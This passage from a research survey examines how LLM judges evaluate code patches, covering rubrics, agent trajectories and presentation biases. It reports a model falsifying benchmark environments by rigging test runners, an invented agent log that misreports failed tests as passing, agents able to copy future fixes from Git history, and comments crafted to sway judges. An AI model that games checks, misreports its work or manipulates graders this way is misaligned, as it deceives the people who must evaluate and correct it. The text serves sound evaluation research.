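If a judge rejects a patch that passes the tests, it may have misread the code or found a fault that the tests miss. One of Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics could lead a judge to do either. The rubric is for a bug in Django, where a database query's `ordered` property shows whether the results are sorted. For some queries that group rows, `ordered` was true although the results had no order. An agent's patch passed every test by clearing the sort order whenever a query gains a computed column.

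One item in the rubric requires `ordered` to stay true when the caller has explicitly asked for sorted results. Judging by the diff, the patch violates this, because it would also discard an order that the caller had set earlier. Another item requires the change to stay within lines 1218 to 1230 of one file. A judge that rejects the patch for discarding the caller's order has probably found a real bug, but editing other lines wouldn't by itself show that the patch is wrong.

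The first objection is also easy to test. A developer could sort a query by name, add a count to it and see whether the results are still in order. A judge's objections are much more useful when they give a specific input, the result the patch would give and the result it should give, because someone can then run the example and dismiss the objection if the patch behaves correctly.

If the patch behaves differently from the reference, someone has to decide which behavior is right. Wang and colleagues had a working test for each of the 77 patches they inspected, and read the issue and both patches. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Issues often don't define what should happen for unusual inputs, so a patch can differ from the reference without breaking any stated requirement. The judge's error rate would be very different depending on whether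 all 51 were counted as judge errors or as discoveries. It is better to report them separately, or to ask the project's maintainers what they intended.

When a judge accepts a patch that fails a test, it is best to examine that test first. If the test imports a function whose name isn't in the issue, as in the pylint example, the failure doesn't show whether the bug is fixed. If the test checks a result that the issue clearly describes, the judge made a mistake. The hard cases are tests of behavior that the issue doesn't mention but that a careful programmer might infer from the code.

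Reviewing only the disagreements biases the judge's measured accuracy upward, because corrections can only raise it. Suppose a judge and the tests agree on 850 of 1,000 patches. Reviewers examine the other 150 and find that the judge was right about 50, which raises its measured accuracy from 85% to 90%. But if the judge and the tests were both wrong about 60 of the 850, the judge's true accuracy is 84%. CodeStory's SymPy patch could easily be among such shared errors, since it passes the tests and looks reasonable in the diff. Researchers can estimate the number of shared errors by also reviewing a random sample of the patches on which the judge and the tests agree.

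## Experiments on what the judge is shown: patches, repositories and traces

CodeStory's SymPy patch passes its tests and looks reasonable as a diff, so a patch-only judge can easily miss the fault that the tests miss. To find it, the judge would have to read the definitions of `im` and `is_zero`, or run the patched code on a point with an imaginary coordinate. Researchers have therefore tried showing judges more, including the repository, test output and the agent's trajectory. The gains have been uneven. A judge with access to a repository may never open the relevant file, and a trajectory contains the agent's opinion of its own work as well as the evidence for it.

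### Evidence and claims in a trajectory

A trajectory contains execution traces (such as test logs), the agent's actions and their outputs, and the agent's own account of its work, which usually ends with a summary. A judge can check the logs and the actions, but the account is a claim that needs support from a log or an action.

| Material | Example | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
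| Execution trace | A test log with two failures | Run the same tests on the final patch | The log may describe an earlier version of the patch |
| Actions and outputs | A search for every caller of a function | Repeat the search in the repository | The agent may have searched only one folder |
| The agent's account | "All tests pass" | Find the log that supports it | It may be out of date or false |

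*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a judge. The model works inside a harness, an ordinary program that carries out its tool calls and keeps the records. The model files each finding in a named slot, and the harness grades the slot. An "open" slot is empty, and a "filled" slot has text but no source. A "cited" slot points to a line of code, and the harness checks that the line exists but not that the model understood it. A slot becomes "witnessed" only when the harness has run something and recorded the result. If the model writes that it reproduced a crash, the slot can't rise above "cited" until the harness reproduces the crash itself.

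Even a test log is only as reliable as the environment that produced it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents make a long series of changes to a project. Its builders asked GPT-5.6 Sol to repair test environments that had failed an automatic acceptance check, and the model falsified some of them. In some of the repaired environments, the builders later found code in the test runner that changed a pass into a failure, which made a test appear to detect the original bug. Other environments treated the reference patch as a special case. The builders dropped all 32 environments their audit flagged and moved grading into a separate container that the agent under test can't alter.

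### How to inspect a trajectory

The judge begins by listing the agent's edits and test runs in order. It can then work through six checks.

1. Find a command that triggered the bug before the agent edited the source code. The command should fail with the reported error. An import error or a missing package doesn't count.
2. Find the same command after the edit and check that it succeeds. If the agent changed the script in between, compare the two versions, because a script that now catches the exception will succeed whether or not the bug is gone.
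3. Compare the last edit with the last test run. If the edit came later, the results describe an earlier version of the patch. Commands such as `git checkout` and `git stash` also change files, so they count as edits.
4. Look for changed or skipped tests. The diff shows deleted assertions and new skip markers, but only the logged command shows that the agent excluded a test by name or ran one file instead of the whole suite. An unexplained drop in the number of tests run is another warning sign.
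5. Check any failure that the agent dismissed as unrelated. If it really is unrelated, the same test should fail on the original code. If the agent never ran the test there, its explanation is a guess.
6. Match each claim in the final message to a logged output, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. A supporting output has to come from the final version of the patch.

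An agent can write a good fix without running anything, so a patch can be valid even if it fails some of these checks. When a result is missing, it is sensible to run the missing command. A patch that passes all six checks can still fix only the symptom. CodeStory's agent could have reproduced the SymPy crash, seen it disappear and reported every test result accurately, and its patch would still have switched off the check. The judge can use the procedure to decide how far to trust the agent's evidence, but still has to decide whether the change removes the cause.

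#### A worked example

In this invented log, an agent works on the accounting program from the earlier rubric example, in which imported invoices lack a currency.

| Step | Action | Logged output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run `repro.py`, which imports a spreadsheet invoice and opens a report | `ValueError: invoice has no currency` |
| 2 | Edit the spreadsheet importer to set the currency | File saved |
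| 3 | Run `repro.py` again | Report opened |
| 4 | Run the full test suite | 48 passed |
| 5 | Move the new code into a function that both importers call | Files saved |
| 6 | Run the full test suite | 46 passed, 2 failed (both for the bank feed) |
| 7 | Write a note calling the failures "unrelated to this change" | None |
| 8 | Edit the shared function again | File saved |
| 9 | Submit the patch | None |

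The agent's final message reads: "I fixed the root cause for both import paths. The report now opens correctly and all 48 tests pass."

The agent reproduced the bug before editing, and the same script succeeded at step 3. It ran all 48 tests at steps 4 and 6. But the message gives the result from step 4, and two tests failed at step 6. The agent's explanation for those failures is also doubtful. Both tests had passed at step 4, and the agent changed only the importers between the two runs, so that change is the likely cause unless the tests are unreliable.

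The edit at step 8 may have repaired the damage or made it worse. No test or script ran afterward, so the log doesn't show whether the submitted patch works. Even the claim that the report opens correctly is based on a run that preceded two edits. A judge should rerun the script and the tests if it can run code, and otherwise report that the final patch is untested.

A judge shown only the patch might well rate it above a narrower fix, because setting the currency in a shared function is good design. A judge that also read the final message would see a false claim there, but no evidence that it was false.

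#### False beliefs about earlier steps

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, studied agents that act on false beliefs about their own progress. In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, separately about passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open the chat with Mark, but the command was malformed and the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's password information to Mike. An agent that declares a bug fixed after a failing test makes a similar mistake by trusting its plan over the test output.

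These mistakes are hard to study because an agent may behave differently each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore save the full context just before the risky decision and ask a model for only the next action. A second model judges whether that action is faithful to the task instructions, the agent's history and its current observations. The judge's prompt is specific to the kind of risk, such as a command that didn't have the expected effect. The judge assesses only one action, which should be easier than finding the mistake in a long log.

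Faithfulness is separate from the validity of the patch. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can also go wrong through poor planning or ignorance of the software. Such an agent might report every test result accurately and still write a bad fix.

#### Fixes from the repository's history

A trajectory can also reveal where a fix came from. The original environments for *BOBA* contained each project's full Git history, including the accepted solutions to later tasks, which an agent could have displayed with ordinary Git commands. The metadata of installed packages also included the project's future version, from which an agent could have worked out what to look for. *BOBA* does not establish that any agent copied a solution.

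A copied fix may have the same diff as an original one, so a judge that sees only the patch can't tell them apart. The trajectory would include the command that displayed the later commit containing the fix. A judge looking for copying should check the trajectory for commands that read other branches or later commits, and for downloads of newer releases.

### Adding the agent's final message

An agent's final message is the easiest part of its trajectory to give a judge, but it may make the patch sound better than it is. In September 2026, Li tested whether showing judges this message makes them accept more bad patches. The experiment covered 21 agent configurations and 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, or 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Li asked each judge to assess each patch three times, in random order. One prompt contained only the issue and the patch, as in Li's main study.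 Another added the agent's final message, and the third instead added the same agent's message about a different issue.

The unrelated message serves as a placebo. Both messages would raise the acceptance rate if any confident text made a judge more lenient, but only the agent's own message would do so if the judge were responding to its content.

The table gives the change in the false acceptance rate, in percentage points, for roughly 820 patches that had failed the tests.

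| Judge | Own message compared with patch alone | 95% interval | Own message compared with unrelated message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to +1.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to +3.5 | +0.7 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and two of the three comparisons with the patch alone show a decrease rather than the increase Li had predicted. The message didn't help judges recognize good patches either. Acceptance of passing patches fell by less than half a point for every judge, and the Youden index changed by 0.01 or less.

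The intervals make a large average effect unlikely, although an increase of one to three points remains possible. Opposite effects for different agents could also cancel out in the average. With Gemini as the judge, the effect ranged from a 20-point decrease to an 11-point increase, depending on the agent. But each agent contributed only about 40 failing patches, and the other two judges showed no such pattern, so the variation could be due to chance.

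Li also measured how often a judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same. When the judges received the same patch-only prompt again, well after the original request, they repeated their verdicts 88% to 92% of the time. Someone who added the message and compared the new verdicts with old ones could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the message. Li avoided this by collecting new patch-only verdicts at the same time as the others.

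A plausible explanation is that agents announce success whether or not their patches work, so a judge learns little from the announcement and can reasonably ignore it. Li's experiment doesn't test this explanation. It covers only the final message, cut off at 6,000 characters, and the judges never saw the agent's reasoning, commands or test logs. Li also cites Advani (2026), which describes confident closing messages misleading judges, so the result may not hold for other tasks and prompts.

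### Adding the whole trajectory

Raghavendra and colleagues withheld trajectories from their grader because of a finding in *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The results of that experiment are more favorable to trajectories than this decision suggests.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, on correct and incorrect trajectories. This judge reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and predicts YES or NO. They used it to choose among one agent's 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. To find out which parts of the input mattered, they trained other versions of the judge without some of them.

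| What the judge sees | Accuracy | Issues for which the chosen patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

With the full trajectory, the judge chose a passing patch for 26 more of the 500 issues (5.2%). Most of this gain remained when the agent's thoughts were removed, so it came mainly from the actions and their outputs. The thoughts contributed more to accuracy, and removing them eliminated 3.0 of the 3.8 points gained. The two measures may differ because accuracy also depends on comparing patches for different bugs. An agent's remarks might show that it found a bug difficult, which would help a judge predict failure but wouldn't help it choose among attempts at the same bug.

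The evidence that thoughts can mislead the judge comes from a separate analysis, in which Jain and colleagues measured the model's attention, or how strongly it drew on each part of its input, as it produced its answer. In the example they show, a SymPy trajectory that the judge wrongly accepted, the two passages with the most attention were the agent's own statements, including "Great! The fix works" and a list in which it claimed to have handled the edge cases.

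That is suggestive, but it is only one example, and heavy attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the verdict. Removing the confident statements and checking whether the verdict changed would be a stronger test. Jain and colleagues also interpret the patch-only judge's lower score as a sign that the full judge relies on superficial cues. The lower score could equally mean that the full judge makes good use of the test logs.

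#### Why the two results can both hold

Li's result and Jain and colleagues' finding are compatible because the judges and inputs differed. Li prompted general-purpose models and added one message. Jain and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of words of reasoning, commands and output. If successful agents sounded more confident in the training examples, that model could have learned to treat confidence as a sign of success. Li's models were not trained on these trajectories.

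Trajectories can mislead a judge in some cases and still improve its accuracy overall. If, out of 1,000 verdicts, adding trajectories corrects 60 wrong ones and turns 25 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 3.5 points, even though confident reasoning in the trajectories may have caused the 25 new errors.

Withholding trajectories still makes sense when developers reward an agent for high scores from the judge. If the judge reads the agent's reasoning, the agent may learn to write more persuasive reasoning instead of better patches. Raghavendra and colleagues cite this risk as one of their reasons for withholding trajectories. For a judge that only reviews finished patches, the results in *R2E-Gym* favor keeping the commands and logs and removing the agent's thoughts, which preserves most of the trajectory's benefit for choosing among patches.

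#### Combining a judge with test runs

Jain and colleagues also trained a second agent to write tests for each issue and ran them on the 26 patches. Choosing patches using these tests and the project's existing ones gave a passing patch for 43.7% of issues, about the same as the judge with full trajectories. Combining the tests with the judge gave 51.0%. Always choosing a passing patch when there was one would have given 64.4%.

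The combined method first keeps only the judge's highest-rated patches, then ranks them mainly by test results, using the judge's score to break ties. The two methods work well together because they have different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so many patches were tied. On a small number of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. Narrowing the field first reduces the harm from such tests. Running only the project's existing tests on the judge's top choices gave 47.4%, so the newly written tests contributed about half of the improvement over the judge alone.

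#### Trajectories for judges that can look for themselves

How much a trajectory helps a judge depends on whether the judge can get the same information another way. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared an ordinary language-model judge with an agent judge, which can inspect the files that a coding agent produced. Both assessed whether the work met 365 requirements, in tasks that involved building software rather than fixing bugs. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with a consensus of human evaluators on work by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent.

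| Judge | Without trajectories | With trajectories | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 60.4% | 70.8% | 10.4 points |
| Agent judge | 90.4% | 92.1% | 1.6 points |

The trajectory was much more useful to the judge that couldn't inspect the work on its own. For the agent judge, the gain from the trajectory was about six requirements, while being able to inspect files added 20 to 30 points. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly explains the difference by noting that a judge restricted to the material it receives can't obtain missing evidence before it decides.

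High agreement can also be easy to achieve. Without trajectories, the language-model judge agreed with people on 84% of requirements when it assessed another agent, MetaGPT. *Agent-as-a-Judge* attributes this to how rarely MetaGPT met a requirement.

### Reading the repository without running the code

Even without a working test environment, an agent judge can search the repository for definitions, follow function calls and work out what a test would do. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how well this works and whether making the judge write down its evidence helps.

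The judge decides whether two patches for the same bug would get the same test results. In one example from Django, both patches are meant to print the last two digits of a year before 1000. One calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")` and keeps the last two characters. The other computes the remainder after dividing the year by 100. With Python's built-in `format` function, both would print "76" for the year 476, and a judge that reasoned freely called them equivalent. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes. The diff doesn't show this, and a judge that knows Python well is especially likely to assume that `format` is the built-in function.

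To fix this, Ugare and Chandra have the judge fill in a template they call a certificate. The judge must state what each patch changes, trace every relevant test through the code and predict its result under both patches. It then either gives a test whose results differ or concludes that there is none. With this template, the judge looked up `format` and found the problem.

In the first test, on 170 pairs of patches selected so that similar-looking code often behaved differently, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy as a judge from 78.2% to 88.8%. Most of the improvement came from equivalent pairs. The judge wrongly called 7% of these different, down from 22%, while the share of different pairs it wrongly called equivalent fell only from 21% to 17%. The template also required nearly three times as many steps.

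In a second experiment, which resembles ordinary grading, Ugare and Chandra asked the judge whether each of 200 patches written by one agent was equivalent to the reference patch. Half of the patches passed the tests.

| What the judge sees and how it reasons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and patches, one prompt | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Full text of the changed files as well, one prompt | 82.0% | 87.5% |
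| Repository access, free reasoning | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Repository access, certificate | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Access to the repository improved Opus 4.5's accuracy by only one percentage point. Adding the template, which forced the model to use that access systematically, improved it by another six points, or 12 patches. Sonnet 4.5 gained from both changes, and Sonnet 4.5 with the template outperformed Opus 4.5 without the template.

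The judge had the reference patch and could read the hidden tests, so the 93% figure doesn't apply to bugs that are still open. Ugare and Chandra had disabled Git commands to stop the judge from looking at the Git history.

Writing out its reasoning did not prevent all of the judge's errors. It sometimes assumed what a function did instead of following the call as instructed. When the source code of an outside library was unavailable, it guessed what functions did from their names. It also found real differences between patches but wrongly dismissed them as irrelevant to the tests. A detailed certificate can make a wrong answer look well supported. In a separate experiment on questions about code, the judge traced five functions and concluded that an edge case would cause trouble, but it missed later code that already handled the case.

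Other software can check some of this reasoning. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates a model's reasoning into formal statements and verifies them automatically. On 20 bugs involving uninitialized variables, the method confirmed the model's reasoning in 13 cases. The reasoning in the other seven may still have been correct, since a check can also fail because of an incomplete translation.

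#### Without the reference patch

He and colleagues repeated the comparison under harder conditions. Their judges could read the repository, the patch and the tests, but not the reference patch. Half of the 128 patches passed the tests. Most of the patches were for issues that some agents had solved and others had not, and the projects were too recent for the models to have memorized the fixes.

The study compared a plain agent, an agent with Ugare and Chandra's template, and He and colleagues' own harness. The harness requires the judge to cite specific code for each test it traces, and to make the strongest case for the opposite verdict. The judge can't accept a patch if it has predicted that any test will fail. Before accepting one, it also has to recheck its least certain prediction and account for the tests it didn't trace.

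The error rates below follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores. Runs that ended without a verdict count as errors.

| Model | Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Plain agent | 84% | 6% | 0.09 |
| GLM-5 | Template | 83% | 11% | 0.06 |
| GLM-5 | Harness | 56% | 18% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain agent | 55% | 6% | 0.39 |
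| Claude Opus 4.8 | Template | 56% | 6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Harness | 45% | 14% | 0.42 |

The template made almost no difference here. Even Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one Ugare and Chandra used, accepted more than half of the failing patches when given the template. One likely reason is that it wasn't shown a reference patch. The patches were also selected differently, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the reference patch contributes.

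The harness helped GLM-5 substantially. It mostly made Opus 4.8 a stricter judge, reducing false acceptances but increasing false rejections. He and colleagues don't claim an improvement for that model. The harness figures are averages of three runs and the others are from single runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

He and colleagues removed parts of the harness to find out what helped GLM-5. With the template alone, its F1 score for detecting bad patches was 0.27. Keeping a permanent record of findings raised the score to 0.30, and redesigning the template and blocking contradictory verdicts raised it to 0.38. The full harness, which adds the special requirements for accepting a patch and clears old tool output from the model's context, reached 0.54. It scored just as well when limited to the number of turns the plain agent had used, so more reading doesn't explain the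 gain.

On a harder set of 200 patches, mostly for new features, GLM-5 did little better than chance even with the harness. Opus 4.8 reached 71% accuracy with it, compared with 65.5% for the plain agent. Some of that gain may come from an extra check that He and colleagues designed with this benchmark in mind.

#### Training a judge to explore

A judge can also be trained to explore a repository. *Dockerless* uses a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which first writes two to four questions about the issue and the reference patch, such as where the fix should take effect or what else could break. Separate copies of the model search the repository for the answers with read-only tools. The model then bases its verdict on the patches and the answers.

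On patches for SWE-bench Verified, this judge had a ROC-AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4, the best of four larger models that judged without special training. On a second benchmark covering several programming languages, it scored 0.72, and the best larger model, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.64. Exploration may not be the main reason for the lead, since *Dockerless* also trained its judge on patches with known test results from 3,700 issues, keeping only the examples in which the final verdict matched the tests.

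The same judge was accurate enough to help train a coding agent. Using the judge's score as the reward raised the agent from 60.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while using real test results raised it to 62.4%. The judge had the reference patch for every training issue, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge could replace tests for bugs without a known fix.

### Running the judge's objections

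A judge that can run code can test its objections before reporting them. A study by He and colleagues examined a simple version of this with static analyzers, which search code for likely faults without running it. The analyzers had flagged 475 places where Java code might crash by using a missing value. For each one, GLM-5 had to write a small program that caused the crash. The harness ran the program and counted it only if the crash occurred at the flagged line.

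GLM-5 confirmed 293 of the 475 warnings this way with the harness, and 253 with an ordinary command line. Across these warnings and a smaller set about unclosed files, the harness reduced the average cost per warning from $8.83 to $3.66.

He and colleagues tested GLM-5 on 142 pairs of programs, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. GLM-5 crashed every faulty version. It also submitted attempted crashes for 138 of the 142 repaired versions, and the harness rejected all of them. The task asked for a crash, so these attempts weren't firm judgments that the repaired code was broken. But they show how readily a model can propose a failure that doesn't happen, and a judge that reads code without running it could cite such a failure as a reason to reject a valid patch.

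Failing to find a crash doesn't prove that a patch is valid, since another input might cause one. Crashes are also unusually easy to recognize. The judge could run the earlier patch that labels euro invoices as dollars and see the output, but it would have to know that the invoice was in euros to recognize the error.

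## Experiments that change a patch's presentation but not its behavior

Renaming a variable or adding a comment doesn't change whether a patch fixes a bug, so it shouldn't change a judge's verdict. To test whether it does, researchers get a judge's verdict on some code, change the code's appearance or the surrounding text but not what the program does, and ask for a second verdict. If the verdicts shift in a consistent direction, the judge is responding to something irrelevant. Researchers can use this method even when nobody knows whether the code is correct.

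An edit meant to change only a patch's presentation can accidentally change its behavior. For instance, Python callers can pass arguments by name, so renaming a function's parameter may break code in another file. Most of the experiments use short, self-contained programs, which avoid this problem, so there is much less evidence on repository patches.

### Repeating the same prompt

A verdict can change even if the prompt stays the same, because language models usually generate text partly at random. In Li's experiment with final messages, the three judges repeated their patch-only verdicts 88.5% to 92.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 to 0.80.

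About one verdict in ten changes when the same prompt is repeated. Suppose that adding a comment to 1,000 patches changes 120 verdicts. Repeating the prompt without the comment might have changed 100 anyway, so the total is weak evidence that the comment had an effect. The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should produce about as many new acceptances as new rejections. If 90 of the 120 changes are new acceptances and 30 are new rejections, the comment probably made the judge more lenient.

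Some judges are much less repeatable than Li's. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to programming-contest problems, one that passes its tests and one that fails, and asked each judge twice which was better. When the answers were repairs of faulty programs, a GPT model made the same choice 92.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open-weight model, did so 65.8% of the time. When the answers were unit tests, the figures fell to 69.9% and 50.4%, and choosing at random would give about 50%.

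### The order of two patches

In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 26 judges on the benchmark from which Zhao and colleagues' contest pairs come. They showed the judges every pair in both orders. Some judges' accuracy differed by as much as 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently favored the second answer. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first when the task was to write a program, and with the correct answer second when the task was to repair one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least sensitive to order.

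The order in which edits are shown also matters in more realistic code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which developers asked for an edit to a file they were working on, saw versions by two models and picked one. Judges then compared the same two edits in both orders. The published accuracies imply that GPT-5 chose the same edit both times for about 76% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 for 72% and DeepSeek-R1 for 55%. Chance explains some of the reversals, perhaps many, since the two edits typically differed by only about nine lines. The study didn't repeat any prompt unchanged, so the number due to chance is unknown.

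Newer models can also have this bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries rather than code, Claude Haiku 4.5's choice depended on the order of the summaries in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these, it chose the second summary in both orders, and in one it chose the first in both. DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no preference for either position.

### Comments, names and length

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how small edits affect a judge that sees one program at a time. They took 200 beginner contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect program for every problem. People had written all the programs. Moon and colleagues removed the existing comments and then made one of six edits:

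- a comment saying "correct code"
- a comment presenting the author as an expert
- a comment presenting the author as a beginner
- comments describing the wrong task
- a random 24-letter string in place of each variable name
- an extra function that the program never calls

Six judges decided whether each program was correct. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of Python programs that two of them accepted.

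| Edit | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | +7.5 | +12.1 | +18.6 | +15.4 |
| Expert author | −0.1 | +2.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Beginner author | −5.1 | −7.9 | −11.0 | −6.1 |
| Wrong task | −24.2 | −19.4 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Random names | +2.6 | +7.7 | +8.8 | +11.7 |
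| Unused function | −7.0 | −4.1 | −3.5 | +0.5 |

The comment "correct code" had an even larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B. It raised the share of correct Python programs the model accepted from 49% to 83%, and the share of incorrect ones from 17% to 42%.

This comment mostly made the judges more lenient and had little effect on how well they separated correct programs from incorrect ones. GPT-4o's Youden index fell from 0.48 to 0.43, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.45 to 0.48. Claude had been rejecting many correct programs, so some leniency helped it. In an experiment that used only correct programs, the comment would have seemed to improve both judges greatly.

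Comments describing the wrong task caused the largest drop in acceptance. Such a comment is a fault in a real patch, and a judge could reasonably object to it if asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch. Moon and colleagues asked only whether the program worked, so the changed verdicts were errors.

Giving variables random names generally made judges more lenient. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names lowered acceptance, but names of two or more random letters raised it, and longer names raised it further. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that meaningless names make mistakes harder to find. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) also found that renaming can change a model's conclusions about code that behaves the same, although it tested models on understanding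 code rather than judging it.

Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding many did. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct Python programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. Eight unused functions in a bug fix would be a good reason to reject it as out of scope. Mittal and colleagues found that judges of chat-based programming help preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones.

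Moon and colleagues used judges that are now old, and the Python programs they tested averaged only about 350 characters, so one comment made up a noticeable part of the input. Li's newer judges didn't become more lenient toward repository patches when they also saw the agent's final message. A claim inside the code could still affect judges differently from a message beside it.

### Stated authorship and other labels

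In the table above, the expert comment had almost no effect, while the beginner comment made both judges stricter. Zhao and colleagues tested a wider set of labels by adding short notes about each answer to the judge's prompt, without changing the answers. For example, the notes might describe the first answer as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft.

Every pair appeared both with the correct answer first and with it second, so a judge with no preference for position or label would choose the first answer half the time. The rates in the table, calculated from the published accuracies, show how often two judges chose the first repair. Qwen3-4B gave a usable answer for only about 42% of the repair pairs, so its figures are less certain.

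| Label on the first repair | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 47% |
| Confident tone | 90% | 55% |
| Refined revision | 84% | 58% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 53% |
| By a well-known model | 65% | 50% |
| By the judge's own family | 61% | 47% |
| Long and detailed | 45% | 44% |

Naming a well-known model as the author had a small effect compared with praising the code or its tone. The label "long and detailed" made both judges less likely to choose the first repair. This doesn't contradict the effect of unused functions, because the label only described the repair as long without making it longer.

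The labels influenced hard comparisons most. For Qwen3-4B, the "refined" label raised the share of first choices by about 3 percentage points on easy repairs and 18 on hard ones. The effect on repository patches is therefore hard to predict, because a comment takes up less of a large patch than of a short program, but a judge that sees only the patch may also have less evidence to outweigh it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the labels on the GPT judge only with the correct answer first. Its accuracy on repairs rose from 82.9% to 92.5% with the "refined" label. A judge that simply preferred the labeled repair would have improved in the same way, so the increase does not establish better judging. With the same label, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy rose from 67% to 88% when the correct repair came first but fell from 49% to 20% when it came second.

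Labels may not affect human reviewers in the same way. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling it as written by a person or an AI made no detectable difference to their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. The reviewers surveyed earlier who were less willing to accept AI-written refactorings were reporting their attitudes, which may not match their decisions.

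Anyone who wants a bad patch accepted could use comments and labels like these deliberately to sway a judge.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge that gives high scores to code from its own model family may be biased, or that family may write better code. To separate these explanations, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts for quality statistically and still finds that Claude and GPT judges tend to favor their own families. However, some weaker Claude models hardly favored their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. Neither study is specific to code.

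A judge's preference for its own answers seems to come mostly from the answers themselves rather than from knowing who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that telling a judge its own model family had written the first repair barely changed its choices. A judge may still favor familiar-looking code when it isn't told who wrote it.

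Jiang and colleagues found that judges' accuracy depends on which model wrote the code. Twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given this variation, a judge's accuracy on its own family's code should be compared with other judges' accuracy on the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 73% accurate on its own programs, which was higher than its accuracy on Gemini's but below the 12-judge average of 79%. Both programs in a pair came from the same model, so these results can't show whether a judge prefers one family to another.

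A direct test of whether judges favor bug fixes from their own model family would use patches from several families, labeled by careful reviewers. If GPT judges accepted invalid GPT patches more often than Claude judges did, but were no more likely to accept invalid Claude patches, that would be good evidence of a family preference. None of these studies ran this test on repository patches.

### Remedies

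#### Changing the order

Showing the judge each pair of patches in both orders and averaging the results stops a fixed preference for one position from distorting a benchmark. A team choosing one patch can instead discard the judge's choice if it changes with the order. Using both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and discarding inconsistent choices leaves some pairs undecided.

Consistent answers may still be poor ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered consistently, it agreed with developers on 68% of code completions but only 54% of requested edits. Mittal and colleagues also tested two reward models, which give numerical scores that don't depend on the order of the candidates. These agreed with developers on 46% and 47% of the edits, slightly worse than guessing.

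Scoring each patch separately avoids the order problem too, but it produces many ties. When Jiang and colleagues had QwQ-32B score programs from 1 to 5, it scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in 47%. Breaking the ties at random would give an accuracy of 69%, compared with 77% when the judge compared the programs directly.

#### Removing comments

Stripping comments prevents the largest effects that Moon and colleagues found, but it also removes useful information. Jiang and colleagues call the loss significant, although average accuracy across 12 judges fell only from 70.3% to 69.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 1.3 points. Average accuracy was 71.4% when judges saw the model's whole answer, including the explanation around the code.

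Losing one point seems acceptable if authors might add misleading comments. A team could strip comments when the judge decides whether the fix works and restore them for a separate review of code quality.

#### More samples and more judges

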